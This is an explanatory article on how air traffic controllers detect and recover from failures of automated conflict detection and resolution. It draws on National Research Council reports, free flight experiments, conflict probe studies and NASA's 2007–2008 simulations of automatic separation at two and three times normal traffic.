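# How air traffic controllers recover when automated separation fails

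## How aircraft are kept apart and what recovery requires

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least a prescribed distance apart. This task, called separation assurance, involves finding pairs of aircraft whose predicted paths bring them too close together and changing one of those paths in time. Each such pair is called a conflict. If nobody resolves it, the aircraft come closer than the required minimum, which controllers call a loss of separation. The minimum is miles wide, so the aircraft are still some distance from colliding, but they no longer have the margin meant to prevent a collision.

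Engineers have worked for decades on software that would do both halves of the task, mainly because traffic is growing. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report by a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, ruled out the alternative of hiring more controllers and giving each a smaller piece of sky. It also kept the human in the system as a backup, since no designer can foresee everything the software will meet. Sooner or later the automation will miss a conflict or stop working, and a controller will have to recover, which means noticing the failure, understanding the traffic and restoring safe separation. Recovery time is the time from the failure to an effective instruction, and it matters only relative to the time the traffic allows.

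### Sectors, minima and manual control

En-route controllers handle aircraft between the climb away from one airport and the descent towards the next. Control centres divide the airspace into sectors, blocks with both horizontal and vertical boundaries, and each sector has its own controllers and radio frequency. Krauth, Gaume and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, recorded the radio traffic of the Delta sector at the Maastricht centre in the Netherlands. Its three layers, each on its own frequency, cover flight levels 245 to 335, 335 to 365, and everything above. (A flight level is a height in hundreds of feet on a standard pressure setting, so level 335 is about 33,500 feet.) A flight that only crosses the sector should produce at least four transmissions: an instruction and the pilot's repetition of it on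 the way in, and another instruction and repetition on the way out.

Two aircraft are legally separated if they are far enough apart either horizontally or vertically. In the United States, *Radar Separation*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook for controllers, sets the usual en-route horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles below flight level 600 and permits 3 miles in specially defined areas up to flight level 230. The FAA's *Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to flight level 410 and generally 2,000 feet above it.

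Two controllers often share a sector. The planning controller deals with flights before they enter it, while the executive, or tactical, controller talks to the pilots. Without automation, the executive controller scans the radar display for aircraft that are at the same height or about to climb or descend through each other's height. For each pair, the controller estimates where both aircraft will be in a few minutes. If the estimate puts them too close together, the controller tells one of the pilots to turn, change height or change speed. The pilot reads the instruction back, and the controller listens for errors and then checks that the aircraft complies.

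Controllers who do these sums in their heads allow for error by rounding towards the worst case and adding buffers, according to *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, an article in SKYbrary, an online encyclopedia of aviation safety. The habit makes sense given the four weaknesses listed in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the sequel to the 1997 report and the source of the recovery model below. Controllers are poor at watching for rare and unexpected events, extrapolating flight paths through space and time, and holding a lot in working memory, and they tend to see what they expect to see. The report also lists a strength, solving unfamiliar problems, where they can clearly outdo software. Recovery from a failure tests the weaknesses first, because controllers have to notice the rare event before they can solve the problem.

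### Layers of automation, from half an hour to half a minute

Medium-term conflict detection, the usual European form of the conflict probe, has the longest look-ahead time. According to SKYbrary, it uses flight plans and the instructions controllers have entered to detect potential conflicts up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead. In the typical procedure in *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)*, the system notifies the planning controller of a potential conflict, and the planner assesses it and decides whether to act or monitor it. A "what-if" function lets the planner test a change before anyone tells the pilot.

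For conflicts closer in time, some centres give the executive controller a tactical tool with a horizon of five to eight minutes. It uses the aircraft's current tracks, and many versions also use flight plans. It can also flag pairs that would lose separation if one aircraft failed to make a planned manoeuvre. Its precision permits gentler instructions and tighter spacing, but SKYbrary cautions that this leaves less room for error. Versions that use only surveillance data are unreliable for climbing and descending aircraft, whose ground speed may change by more than 100 knots, so they can miss a conflict even when working normally.

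Short-term conflict alert is a safety net that covers the next one or two minutes. Most versions project each aircraft's current track forward and raise an alarm if a breach of separation is imminent. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership for modernising air traffic management, controllers must then assess the situation and act at once. The software needs careful tuning, because settings sensitive enough to catch every real conflict also set off alarms in many harmless situations. In an example from the National Research Council, an alarm detects 99.9% of hazards and sounds in 5.9% of harmless situations, and one situation in a thousand is hazardous. A million situations would then produce 999 true alarms and nearly 59,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 60 would be real. Controllers who experience this many false alarms may come to doubt the real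 ones.

The last layer is the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), which is carried on the aircraft and works independently of the ground. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic, describes how the most common form, TCAS II, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. Between flight levels 200 and 420, it normally gives the pilots a traffic advisory 48 seconds before the closest point of approach and a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed, 35 seconds before it. The designers allowed five seconds for the pilot to react to the first command. A European Union (2025) regulation requires such equipment on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers.

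This system prevents collisions but does not preserve separation. At these heights it is designed to provide 600 feet of vertical distance, less than the controller's 1,000. A controller who leaves a conflict to the on-board system has therefore already failed at separation assurance, even if nobody is harmed.

The layers also share inputs. A bad flight plan may stop the medium-term probe from detecting conflicts without affecting the short-term alert, but a loss of surveillance data can disable the alert and the tactical tool and also remove the controller's own picture of the traffic.

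### Situation awareness and complacency

How fast a controller can step in depends on what the controller already knows about the traffic. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness, and the standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant facts, such as an aircraft's position at flight level 350 and its eastward heading. The second is understanding how those facts relate, for instance that another aircraft is coming the other way at the same flight level. The third is projecting what will happen, in this case that the two will meet in six minutes. Recovery needs the third level, and a controller can lose it while still reading every label on the screen correctly.

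Experimenters measure controllers' awareness in two main ways. With freeze probes, they stop a simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask questions, such as which aircraft were climbing or which pair would have come into conflict next. The score is the share of correct answers. The drawback is that this tests memory, so controllers who know exactly where to look something up, and so never memorise it, do badly. With online probes, the traffic keeps moving and the displays stay on. The experimenter asks whether the controller is ready for a question, then asks it and times the answer. A quick correct answer counts as good awareness, and a long delay before accepting the question suggests a high workload. The drawback is that the questions add to the controller's work. Neither method measures recovery, and a good score shows only that the controller had awareness, which is one of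 the things recovery requires.

Complacency means checking automation less when it has usually been right. The National Research Council cited a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people were worse at detecting failures in a task when consistently reliable automation performed it than when they did it by hand. The effect is strongest when people have several tasks at once and weaker when monitoring is their only job, which suggests that they move their attention to where it seems more useful. Better automation fails less often, so people get less practice at handling failures and are more likely to miss those that occur.

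A second mechanism, which does not depend on trust, is that people remember changes less well when someone or something else makes them. The panel found the evidence for this fairly compelling. It concluded that controllers need to see what the automation is doing, but that this alone will not keep them aware, because they seem to remember the state of the traffic by making choices about it. Most of the evidence came from cockpits and laboratories, though the panel also cited a 1997 study by Isaac that linked automatic updating of flight strips, the records controllers keep for each flight, to lost awareness when radar failed.

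### Ten levels of automation

Whether a controller has made any choices depends on what the software leaves open. The National Research Council used a scale that it credited to the engineer Thomas Sheridan:

1. The human does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer presents all the options.
3. It cuts the options to a few.
4. It recommends a single option.
5. It carries out the recommendation once the human agrees.
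6. It goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a set time.
7. It goes ahead and always tells the human afterwards.
8. It tells the human afterwards only on request.
9. It tells the human afterwards only if its own program so determines.
10. It decides and acts with no reference to the human.

In 1998 the National Research Council confined this scale to decisions and added two others. One covers how far the software filters, combines and distributes information, and whether it displays a confidence level. The other covers whether actions are carried out manually or automatically. A conflict probe can therefore rank high on the information scale while leaving every decision to the controller. The panel also warned against treating the levels as evenly spaced.

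For tasks with much uncertainty and risk, however, the National Research Council recommended that automation do no more than suggest a single option, which is level 4 on the scale. Instructions to aircraft belong in this class, since a pilot may be unable to comply or may comply wrongly. Software that resolves conflicts without waiting for approval is at level 6 or above, which exceeds that limit. The panel would accept higher levels if the design prevented the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork and allowed recovery from failure. Later researchers often refer to the "degree of automation", which covers information, decision and action together, and they disagree about whether a higher degree makes failures harder to handle.

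### How automation fails

In a missed conflict, the automation keeps running and may resolve a dozen other conflicts correctly, but it misses one pair of aircraft or detects them too late to resolve the conflict automatically. The two aircraft may be the only visible sign of a problem on the display, and the controller has had good reason to stop looking for such pairs. In an outage, the automation or a system it depends on stops altogether. Controllers usually notice immediately, but they have to take over separating every aircraft in the sector at once.

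Gradual degradation, such as a sensor losing precision or predictions drifting, is harder to pinpoint because no single moment marks the failure. The National Research Council gave the example of a cruise ship that slowly drifted off course and ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite navigation failed silently. The crew had other sources of position information but did not check them. The panel also described intermittent faults, which disappear before anyone can confirm their cause. It distinguished single failures from multiple ones, in which a common cause such as a power cut disables several components, or two unrelated faults coincide and confuse the diagnosis.

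The severity of a failure depends as much on the traffic as on the fault. Losing radar is far less serious in an empty sector than in a saturated one.

More testing cannot remove the problem entirely. An engineer who tests a beam at two nearby loads can trust it at the loads between, but software can't be trusted this way because a slightly different input can send the program down another path. The panel's example was the crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse in 1994. The autopilot software had calculated a schedule of vertical speeds to level the aircraft off smoothly, based on the conditions when the level-off mode engaged. During a simulated engine failure, it kept following the schedule as if both engines were delivering full power, and the aircraft pitched up, lost speed and crashed. The program had run as written in circumstances its designers had not anticipated, and a conflict probe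 can miss a conflict in the same way.

### The 1998 recovery model

The National Research Council combined these ideas in a diagram of failure recovery. Arrows marked plus or minus run from automation, on the left, through the traffic and the controller to two amounts of time.

Automation raises the capacity of the airspace, which is usually why organizations buy it. It may also raise density, the number of aircraft in a given volume. When aircraft are closer together, controllers have less time to respond to a failure and fewer safe solutions. In the extreme case, there is no safe solution.

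The other set concerns the controller. Automation tends to make traffic more complex because flights leave the standard routes for paths tailored to each aircraft. Complexity directly lowers the controller's awareness, and density lowers it by increasing the monitoring workload. Manual skill fades with disuse, though the panel admitted that nobody knew how much this applied to controllers. A controller with less awareness and less skill will take longer to recover. Recovery time also depends on the individual, the help available from colleagues, the difficulty of the problem, and how far the controller expected the failure.

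At the right of the diagram the panel plotted both times against the level of automation, with recovery time rising and available time falling. Safety depends on the gap:

margin = time available − recovery time

While the margin is positive, the controller can restore separation before the aircraft run out of room. A separate part of the diagram represents failures, whose probability depends on the reliability of the equipment, the software and the people. Very reliable automation with a negative margin would rarely fail, but when it did, nobody could restore separation in time.

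The panel acknowledged that the rising curve of recovery time was plausible but hypothetical. It assumed, without measuring it, that a less skilled and less aware controller responds more slowly. The whole diagram was qualitative, with no numbers on either axis, so it can't establish where the two lines cross or whether they cross at all.

Several arrows in the diagram can also point the other way. Software that evens out the bunching of traffic may raise capacity without changing density, so the diagram gives density both a plus and a zero. The National Research Council's summary omits that qualification and predicts denser traffic. Awareness may also improve, because a display that projects flight paths forward does some of the controller's hardest mental work and frees attention for the traffic as a whole. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support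 tools ease complex traffic management tasks* reports that controllers who had medium-term detection and related tools showed better awareness in European simulations of normal operations. That finding does not establish whether the gain survives the sudden loss of those tools. The effect on skill is also uncertain. Controllers who no longer extrapolate flight paths in their heads may get worse at that but better at solving the conflicts they see, with a net gain in control.

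To fill in the missing numbers, the National Research Council called for studies of how people respond to improbable emergencies, and it warned of two ways the results could mislead. Participants in an experiment know that something may go wrong, so researchers need to adjust their response times before applying them to ordinary work. A median response time can also make a system look safe when the slowest responses would not, because half of all controllers take longer than the median. The panel's most direct advice was to design systems so that recovery does not rely on skills likely to fade.

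### The margin in seconds

In a hypothetical example, two aircraft fly head-on at the same height, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, so they close at 16 miles a minute. They are 29 miles apart, and the automation has missed the conflict. In 90 seconds they will be 5 miles apart and lose separation. They will pass each other about 19 seconds later.

The controller decides on a 30-degree turn, which moves an aircraft sideways at half its speed (the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5), or 4 miles a minute. The aircraft gains the required 5 miles in 75 seconds. If both aircraft turn, to opposite sides of the original line of flight, they open the gap twice as fast and need 38 seconds.

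In the time left, the controller has to notice the conflict, decide what to do and give an instruction, and the pilot has to start the turn. Krauth and colleagues compiled measurements of two parts of this sequence. In FAA simulations in the early 1990s, controllers with a prototype advisory tool typically gave a spoken instruction 12 to 18 seconds after an alert, and the slowest 5% took about 30 seconds or more. In a 2022 study by Lutz and colleagues, pilots took 17 seconds on average to begin changing heading.

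| | One aircraft turns | Both turn |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the aircraft pass | 109 s | 109 s |
| Time to gain 5 miles sideways | 75 s | 38 s |
| Left for noticing, deciding, speaking and starting the turn | 34 s | 71 s |
| After 17 s for the pilot to start the turn | 17 s | 54 s |
| After 12 to 18 s for the controller to decide and speak | −1 to 5 s | 36 to 42 s |

If one aircraft turns, the controller has at most five seconds to notice a conflict that has not triggered an alarm. If two turn, the controller has over half a minute, minus the time needed to give a second instruction on the same frequency.

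These figures make the controller's position look better than it is, because they treat the turn as instantaneous. An airliner banked at 25 degrees needs about 28 seconds to turn 30 degrees at this speed, which sets its sideways progress back by about 14 seconds. Pilots also respond more slowly in the cruise. In *Analysis and prediction of pilot response time to air traffic control clearances* (2025), Wüstenbecker, Renkhoff and colleagues examined about 830,000 instructions from Swedish airspace. They found that aircraft took an average of 20.5 seconds to begin responding, with the longest delays at high flight levels. That average excludes delays of 90 seconds or more.

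A change of height may be the better choice. Once an aircraft is descending at 2,600 feet a minute, the average rate in the same Swedish data, it covers 1,000 feet in 23 seconds. But pilots were slower to begin changes of level than turns. The controller also has to know that the level below is free, and in a crowded sector another aircraft may already be there.

Suppose the controller notices nothing until the short-term alert sounds, one minute before loss of separation. The aircraft will pass 79 seconds after the alert. Turning one of them leaves four seconds for everything else, which is far too few. Turning both leaves 41 seconds. The pilots use 17 of these and the controller 12 to 18, leaving a margin of 6 to 12 seconds. A controller among the slowest 5% would have no margin. The on-board systems would issue their commands 16 seconds before loss of separation, when the aircraft are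 still about 9 miles apart and 35 seconds from passing.

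## Passive monitoring and missed conflicts in the free flight experiments

Free flight was a 1990s proposal to let pilots choose their own routes, heights and speeds and mostly keep their own distance from other aircraft. RTCA, an American organisation that develops aviation standards, described it in 1995. *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) lists the three stages the FAA planned as free scheduling, free routing and free manoeuvring. Satellite navigation would give each crew its exact position, and new equipment would broadcast that position to others. By the last stage, controllers would mostly watch and act only when pilots failed to resolve a conflict themselves.

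In *Effect of free flight conditions on controller performance, workload, and situation awareness*, Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997) thought free flight could greatly increase the use of the airspace. Hoekstra (1998) reported three early studies of the cockpit side, based on a design from NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory: computer simulations with up to 300 aircraft, a safety comparison with existing air traffic control, and a simulator experiment in which eight airline crews flew in up to three times the average traffic density of Western Europe. None of the three studies showed the design to be unfeasible. But the simulator experiment tested pilots, so it left open how well a controller could step in when self-separation failed.

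In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods examined that problem with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, whom they briefed on the rules of the future system. Under those rules the controller manages exceptions, and the difficulty is deciding when to intervene. Early intervention is hard to justify because the pilots might still have solved the problem themselves, but waiting until the need is obvious leaves the controller little time to solve it.

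The full version of free flight never came into service, and by 1999 the FAA was using the name for a milder change that gave airlines and pilots more freedom to amend flight plans. The proposal was still useful to researchers because it removed the controller's authority over separation but left the display and traffic unchanged. The same person could see the same traffic once as a controller and once as an onlooker, so psychologists could study controllers who no longer control before software was good enough to replace them. Using free flight to stand in for automation assumes that watching pilots separate themselves is like watching software do it. Controllers lose the separation decisions in both cases, but they may trust pilots and software differently, and these experiments did not test that.

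The underlying issue has persisted since free flight. *Monitoring* (2022), an article from CANSO, the trade association of air traffic service providers, questions whether the industry should be pushing controllers into a monitoring role at all, given that their expertise is in building awareness from fairly raw data.

### Controlling compared with watching

The best-known comparison is Metzger and Parasuraman's *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (2001). Fourteen certified controllers each worked in four conditions on a medium-realism simulator, with an average of 11 aircraft in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. When they were in control, they looked for conflicts and gave instructions to resolve them. When they were monitoring, they only clicked a button to show that they had seen a conflict. The experimenters used the same traffic in both roles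 so that easier conflicts could not explain a difference in results. They rotated the sector and changed the call signs and routes so that the controllers would not recognise the traffic.

Controllers flagged a conflict 251 seconds ahead on average when they were in control and 197 seconds ahead when they were monitoring. Nearly all of that gap came from heavy traffic, where monitoring delayed detection by 118 seconds; in moderate traffic, monitoring did not delay it. For comparison, the head-on pair in the previous section had only 109 seconds before they passed each other. The controllers in this experiment were looking several minutes ahead, so a two-minute delay did not by itself mean a loss of separation, but it used up time that a recovery would need.

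Controllers missed significantly more conflicts in heavy traffic (65%) than in moderate traffic (15%), but monitoring did not significantly increase misses. Because a missed conflict has no detection time, the two-minute delay presumably reflects only the roughly one-third of conflicts that controllers detected. A 65% miss rate among certified controllers suggests that 17 aircraft on unstructured routes was close to the limit of what they could handle in either role. They were not used to such airspace, and Metzger and Parasuraman thought that practice might shrink the deficit.

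Incentives could explain part of the delay, although the same incentives would exist in moderate traffic, where no delay appeared. A controller who has to resolve a conflict benefits from acting early, when a smaller change to an aircraft's flight path can be enough, while one who is only monitoring loses nothing by waiting to be sure.

Willems and Truitt found a similar pattern using a different measure. Their 16 controllers came from 12 American centres and worked an invented sector that was new to all of them. Aircraft entered about once a minute in heavy traffic and half as often in light traffic. During each 30-minute run, an experimenter rang six times with a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher or which would reach an intersection first, and timed the answer. Controllers answered more slowly when they were monitoring, and remembered fewer aircraft positions afterwards.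 Heavy traffic did not affect how quickly they answered when they were in control, but it slowed them sharply when they were monitoring.

Yet the controllers rated their awareness as equally good in both roles. This matters for recovery because a controller who has lost track of the traffic without realising it has no reason to scan harder or ask a colleague for help. It also means that questionnaires are a poor way to check whether a new tool is safe. However, the aircraft in the monitoring runs followed flight plans that kept them apart. The controllers therefore had no failure to detect, and Willems and Truitt could measure only awareness.

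Workload fell during monitoring in the 1999 experiment but stayed the same in the 2001 one. The tasks may explain the difference, because controllers monitoring in 1999 had deliberately vague instructions and nothing to find, whereas those in 2001 had to search for conflicts throughout. If so, monitoring is light work only when the controller isn't actively searching for conflicts. Alternatively, workload in 2001 may have been so high in every condition that no difference could show.

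Willems and Truitt also tracked eye movements. Controllers scanned in a more regular sequence when they monitored than when they controlled, and in a less regular one when traffic was heavy. Monitoring did not change how often or how long they looked at things, but it slowed their answers to questions about what they had seen. The researchers suspected that the runs were too short to disturb scanning habits that controllers had practised for years. The controllers had been fully qualified for nine years on average, and each spent one hour of the measured runs monitoring.

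These losses fit the National Research Council's view that controllers remember traffic by making decisions about it. However, Willems and Truitt cite a series of experiments in which controllers' thinking held up or even improved when their flight strips were taken away, because they had less to do. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because removing the strips spared controllers some record-keeping but left them the decisions about separation, which monitoring takes away.

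### Recorded traffic and self-separating aircraft

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, went further and had controllers only watch. They replayed recorded traffic, stopped the replay and asked the controllers what had been on the screen. The controllers could not report many of the aircraft, or details such as where they were and how they were flying. This shows that controllers who only watch can be unaware of much of the traffic, but not that watching is the cause, because nobody in the study controlled the same traffic for comparison. Active controllers also do badly on such memory tests. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, controllers correctly recalled only 17% of altitudes after actively controlling traffic and 6% after monitoring it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

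Controllers monitoring free flight also have to judge whether aircraft are resolving a conflict themselves. Two aircraft on converging paths may be about to lose separation, or one of the crews may already have started to climb. Galster, Duley and colleagues (2001), in *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Workload Under Mature Free Flight*, simulated both situations across four 30-minute scenarios in a sector with a 50-mile radius, which held 11 or 17 aircraft. In some scenarios, pairs of aircraft came into conflict. One aircraft in some pairs changed altitude or speed in time to avoid losing separation. In the other pairs neither did, and a red circle appeared around both aircraft when they lost separation.

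In dense traffic, controllers were poor at detecting the conflicts and at noticing that aircraft had separated themselves. Both mistakes make recovery harder. A controller who overlooks a pilot's evasive climb may give an instruction that undoes it, and one who assumes that the crew is dealing with the problem may intervene too late. Software that resolves conflicts without telling the controller would create the same uncertainty.

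### A conflict aid that misses a conflict

All these experiments took control away from the controller without adding any software. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) added an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft and tested it in two simulated free flight experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers. In the first, the aid was always right, and controllers performed better and had a lower workload with it than without it. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict with it than when they worked manually.

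This is the central finding on missed conflicts because it shows that the problem affects professional controllers, not only students in a laboratory. The obvious explanation is complacency. The controllers had reason to expect a warning before any conflict, so when there was no warning, the traffic appeared safe.

The evidence is limited because the result concerns one conflict, so each controller contributes a single success or failure in each condition. If 8 of 16 controllers missed such a conflict, the true miss rate among all controllers could plausibly lie anywhere between 28% and 72%. An experiment of this size can show that an aid makes detection worse, but it is too small to measure precisely how much worse. Certified controllers are hard to recruit, and later tests of missed conflicts often used students. Metzger and Parasuraman also compared detection, which is only the first step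 in recovery.

Nor does the result mean that controllers are better off without the aid. Suppose that controllers working alone miss 15% of conflicts, as they did in moderate traffic in 2001. Give them an aid that misses 2%, and suppose that they become so inattentive that they catch only half of what it misses. Together they now miss 1%. On these invented figures the aid would have to miss 30% of conflicts before controllers did better alone:

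share missed together = share the aid misses × share of those the controller also misses

The calculation leaves out the time available, which would shrink if managers responded to the aid by putting more aircraft in the sector.

The design of the aid may also matter. In a follow-up, *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*, Parasuraman and Metzger (2005) worried that controllers in heavy traffic would look away from the radar to send text messages to pilots. They tested warnings that did not rely on sight alone and a display that made the aid's predictions easier to follow, and reported that integrated automation improved detection. These features direct attention to conflicts the aid has found, but offer no obvious help with one it has missed.

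Evidence from real traffic suggests a cause other than complacency. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that occurred although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They recorded controllers' eye movements in the field and suggested that examining the potential conflicts the tool presents leaves controllers less time to search for others, though they called the issue far from resolved. A controller who checks every warning could miss a conflict for this reason, without trusting the tool too much. Telling controllers to be more sceptical would then make the problem worse, since they would spend even longer on each warning.

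### Three levels of decision support

Willems and Heiney (2002) describe a more realistic FAA simulation of conflict aids in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*. Sixteen certified controllers worked on operational consoles connected to the same kind of host computer that real centres used. They had paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or a full conflict probe with a what-if function. They worked light and heavy traffic and took turns as executive and planning controller.

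Awareness generally fell as automation increased, but it was worst at the intermediate level, the electronic strips. With the full probe, it held up in light traffic but dropped in heavy traffic. Willems and Heiney explain the drop by how the two controllers share the work. As support increased, the planning controller looked less at the radar and more at the new tool. That was acceptable in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the executive controller needed the planner's help with the radar, and the tool's benefits no longer made up for losing that help.

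Workload rose with automation, whereas Metzger and Parasuraman found that it fell with their reliable aid. The controllers in Atlantic City had never seen the tool before, and operating an unfamiliar system takes extra effort, so some of the added workload might disappear after months of use. When expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it as better with more automation. Controllers trusted the tool more at the higher levels of automation, but less when traffic was heavy.

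One would expect this combination of good performance and weaker awareness to cause trouble when a tool fails, but the experiment varied only automation, traffic and position, and didn't test a tool failure. It therefore can't show how much the weaker awareness would have delayed a controller's response, or whether a partner at the next screen would have made up for it. Most of the free flight experiments used a single controller, so they can't show whether a partner would help either.

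### Missed conflicts in the laboratory and in service

An experimenter who has a controller for only a day or two must make the automation fail within that time. Evidence on how often real conflict probes fail comes from *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), which reanalysed FAA tests of the probe in the agency's en-route computer system. Real traffic contains few conflicts because controllers resolve them, so the engineers shifted recorded flights in time until some came too close. The tests used about 17,000 encounters from Washington and about 11,000 from Chicago, most of them harmless.

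| Traffic and settings | Conflicts detected | Alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, existing settings | 91.6% | 10.5% |
| Washington, best results with changed settings | 91.0% | 19.8% |
| Chicago, all flights | 93.9% | 12.0% |
| Chicago, without flights well off their routes | 98.9% | 24.5% |

In the Washington tests the probe hardly ever missed a conflict completely, so a controller might work for a very long time before it did. To have misses to count, the engineers included late alerts, which make up most of the remaining 8% to 9%. A late alert may still leave a controller enough time to act, so the figure is an upper limit on misses that matter.

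False alerts were far more common, with about nine for every real one in Washington under the existing settings. This affects how the laboratory results apply to such a tool. Controllers who find that nine out of ten alerts are wrong are unlikely to trust the probe enough to be reassured when it gives no alert, and they are more exposed to the trade-off that Lundberg and colleagues describe. If engineers make the probe less sensitive to reduce false alerts, it will miss more conflicts just as controllers come to trust it more.

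Outright misses are rare, so a controller in service would expect one less than participants in an experiment do, which suggests that experiments understate the problem. The unfamiliar airspace and tools make them overstate it, since controllers in service would know their sector better. Nobody can tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

Rein and colleagues also pooled 12 studies of imperfect automation to estimate how accurate it must be before people do better with it than without it. They put the threshold at about 65% correct, with a range of uncertainty from 39% to 72%. Only one of the 12, a 2010 experiment by Rovira and Parasuraman, concerned air traffic control and used certified controllers. An aid that missed a third of conflicts gave them almost no benefit (0.07 standard deviations). An aid that caught every conflict, but a quarter of whose alerts were false, gave a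 moderate benefit (0.49). The analysis included only studies in which participants were trained on the automation's errors or at least warned that it was unreliable, so the 65% threshold applies to people who expected it to make errors.

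## NASA's 2008 test at two and three times normal traffic

In July 2008, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California let software find and resolve nearly all conflicts at two and three times normal traffic density (2x and 3x). The earlier free flight experiments had made pilots responsible for separation, and the conflict aids tested after them only gave advice. The NASA researchers also staged events that caused some conflicts too late for the software to resolve, so controllers had to deal with them in the minutes that remained. This is still the most direct test of recovery in traffic too dense for anyone to manage by hand.

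The traffic densities came from a forecast that American air traffic would triple by 2025, which Homola (2008) cites in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, a master's thesis on the first study in the series. Traffic did not come close to tripling, but the forecast explains why NASA was prepared to consider removing controllers from conflict resolution entirely.

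### The automatic resolver and TSAFE

Both studies used software from the Advanced Airspace Concept, a design by the NASA engineer Heinz Erzberger. Its main component is an automatic resolver, which handles conflicts from about 30 minutes down to 2 minutes before loss of separation. The resolver first classifies the conflict, for instance as two aircraft in level flight or one climbing towards another, and ranks the possible manoeuvres. In the 2007 study it tried turns first, then climbs, then descents. It calculates a full flight path for the first manoeuvre, allowing for the weather and the aircraft's performance. If the aircraft can't fly that path, or if the path fails to clear the conflict or creates a new one, the resolver tries the next manoeuvre. It sends the first path that passes these checks to the aircraft's flight computer by data link, a digital channel that replaces the spoken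 instruction.

A second program takes over when the first has failed or an aircraft has done something unexpected. This is TSAFE, the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment, which Erzberger and Heere, in *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, describe in detail. It needs different mathematics because aircraft can't change direction instantly. The resolver starts by assuming that they can and corrects the error by repeated trials, which works well with more than two minutes to go. Closer in, the turn itself takes up much of the distance that is left:

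turn radius = speed² / (g × tan(bank angle))

where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 480 knots, an aircraft banked at 15 degrees flies a circle with a radius of 12.5 nautical miles. Banking at 30 degrees cuts that to 5.8 miles, still more than the 5-mile minimum.

TSAFE therefore calculates each turn as an arc followed by a straight line. It compares twelve options: eight in which one aircraft turns left or right at either bank angle, and four in which both turn at the steeper angle. If none of them keeps the aircraft 5 miles apart, it picks the pair of turns that leaves the most distance between them at their closest point.

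Erzberger and Heere work through an example in which one aircraft flies north at 400 knots and another flies west at 480 knots towards its path. They calculate that the two would lose separation after about 73 seconds. The westbound aircraft can prevent this by immediately turning right 22.5 degrees at the gentler bank angle. One minute later, no turn can prevent a loss of separation, even if both aircraft bank at 30 degrees. The best pair of turns brings them within 4.5 miles, and the worst within 1.6.

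In Erzberger and Heere's proposal, the controller sees an alert two minutes before loss of separation, along with the turn that the TSAFE software is set to send. Over the next minute, the controller can block the turn and take over, order TSAFE to send it immediately, or do nothing. If the controller does nothing, TSAFE sends the turn one minute before loss of separation, overriding the controller's latest instruction to that aircraft. Erzberger and Heere called these times estimates and wanted simulations with real controllers to settle them.

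### Resolving conflicts by hand in August 2007

The first study tested only the resolver. The nine participants were four retired controllers, each with more than 20 years' experience, and five aviation students or recent graduates. Each participant worked two combined sectors, one from the Kansas City centre and one from Indianapolis, which together held about 30 aircraft at normal density (1x), 60 at 2x and 90 at 3x.

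Conflicts increase faster than traffic because they involve pairs of aircraft. Thirty aircraft form 435 possible pairs, and 90 form 4,005, about nine times as many. The researchers scaled their targets accordingly, aiming for 8 conflicts per half-hour run at normal traffic (1x), 32 at 2x and 72 at 3x. Late changes to the winds and routes altered the counts, and the two 3x scenarios ended up with 61 and 73.

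In the manual mode, participants resolved conflicts by drawing a new path with a planning tool and sending it by data link. In the interactive mode, they could also request a solution from the resolver, then accept, change or reject it. The researchers ran the same traffic a third time with the resolver working alone.

The first of these modes was called "manual", but Homola admits that it wasn't fully manual, because software detected all the conflicts. It highlighted each conflict up to 12 minutes ahead, coloured it by urgency and dimmed every other aircraft until it was barely visible. The researchers told participants that the detection was completely accurate and that they should trust it. Participants also didn't have to talk to pilots or accept aircraft from other sectors.

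Even so, the participants could not cope at 3x. Homola reports these average losses of separation per run:

| Traffic | Manual | Interactive | Resolver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2x | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 3x | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

At three times normal traffic, participants resolving conflicts manually had nearly one loss of separation a minute. The number of losses equalled about 42% of the number of conflicts in the scenarios, although some losses may have come from new conflicts that the participants' own manoeuvres created. Participants abandoned a manual run at this traffic level on four occasions, and one of the retired controllers gave up both times. Afterwards, participants rated their peak workload at an average of 6.94 on a scale of one to seven.

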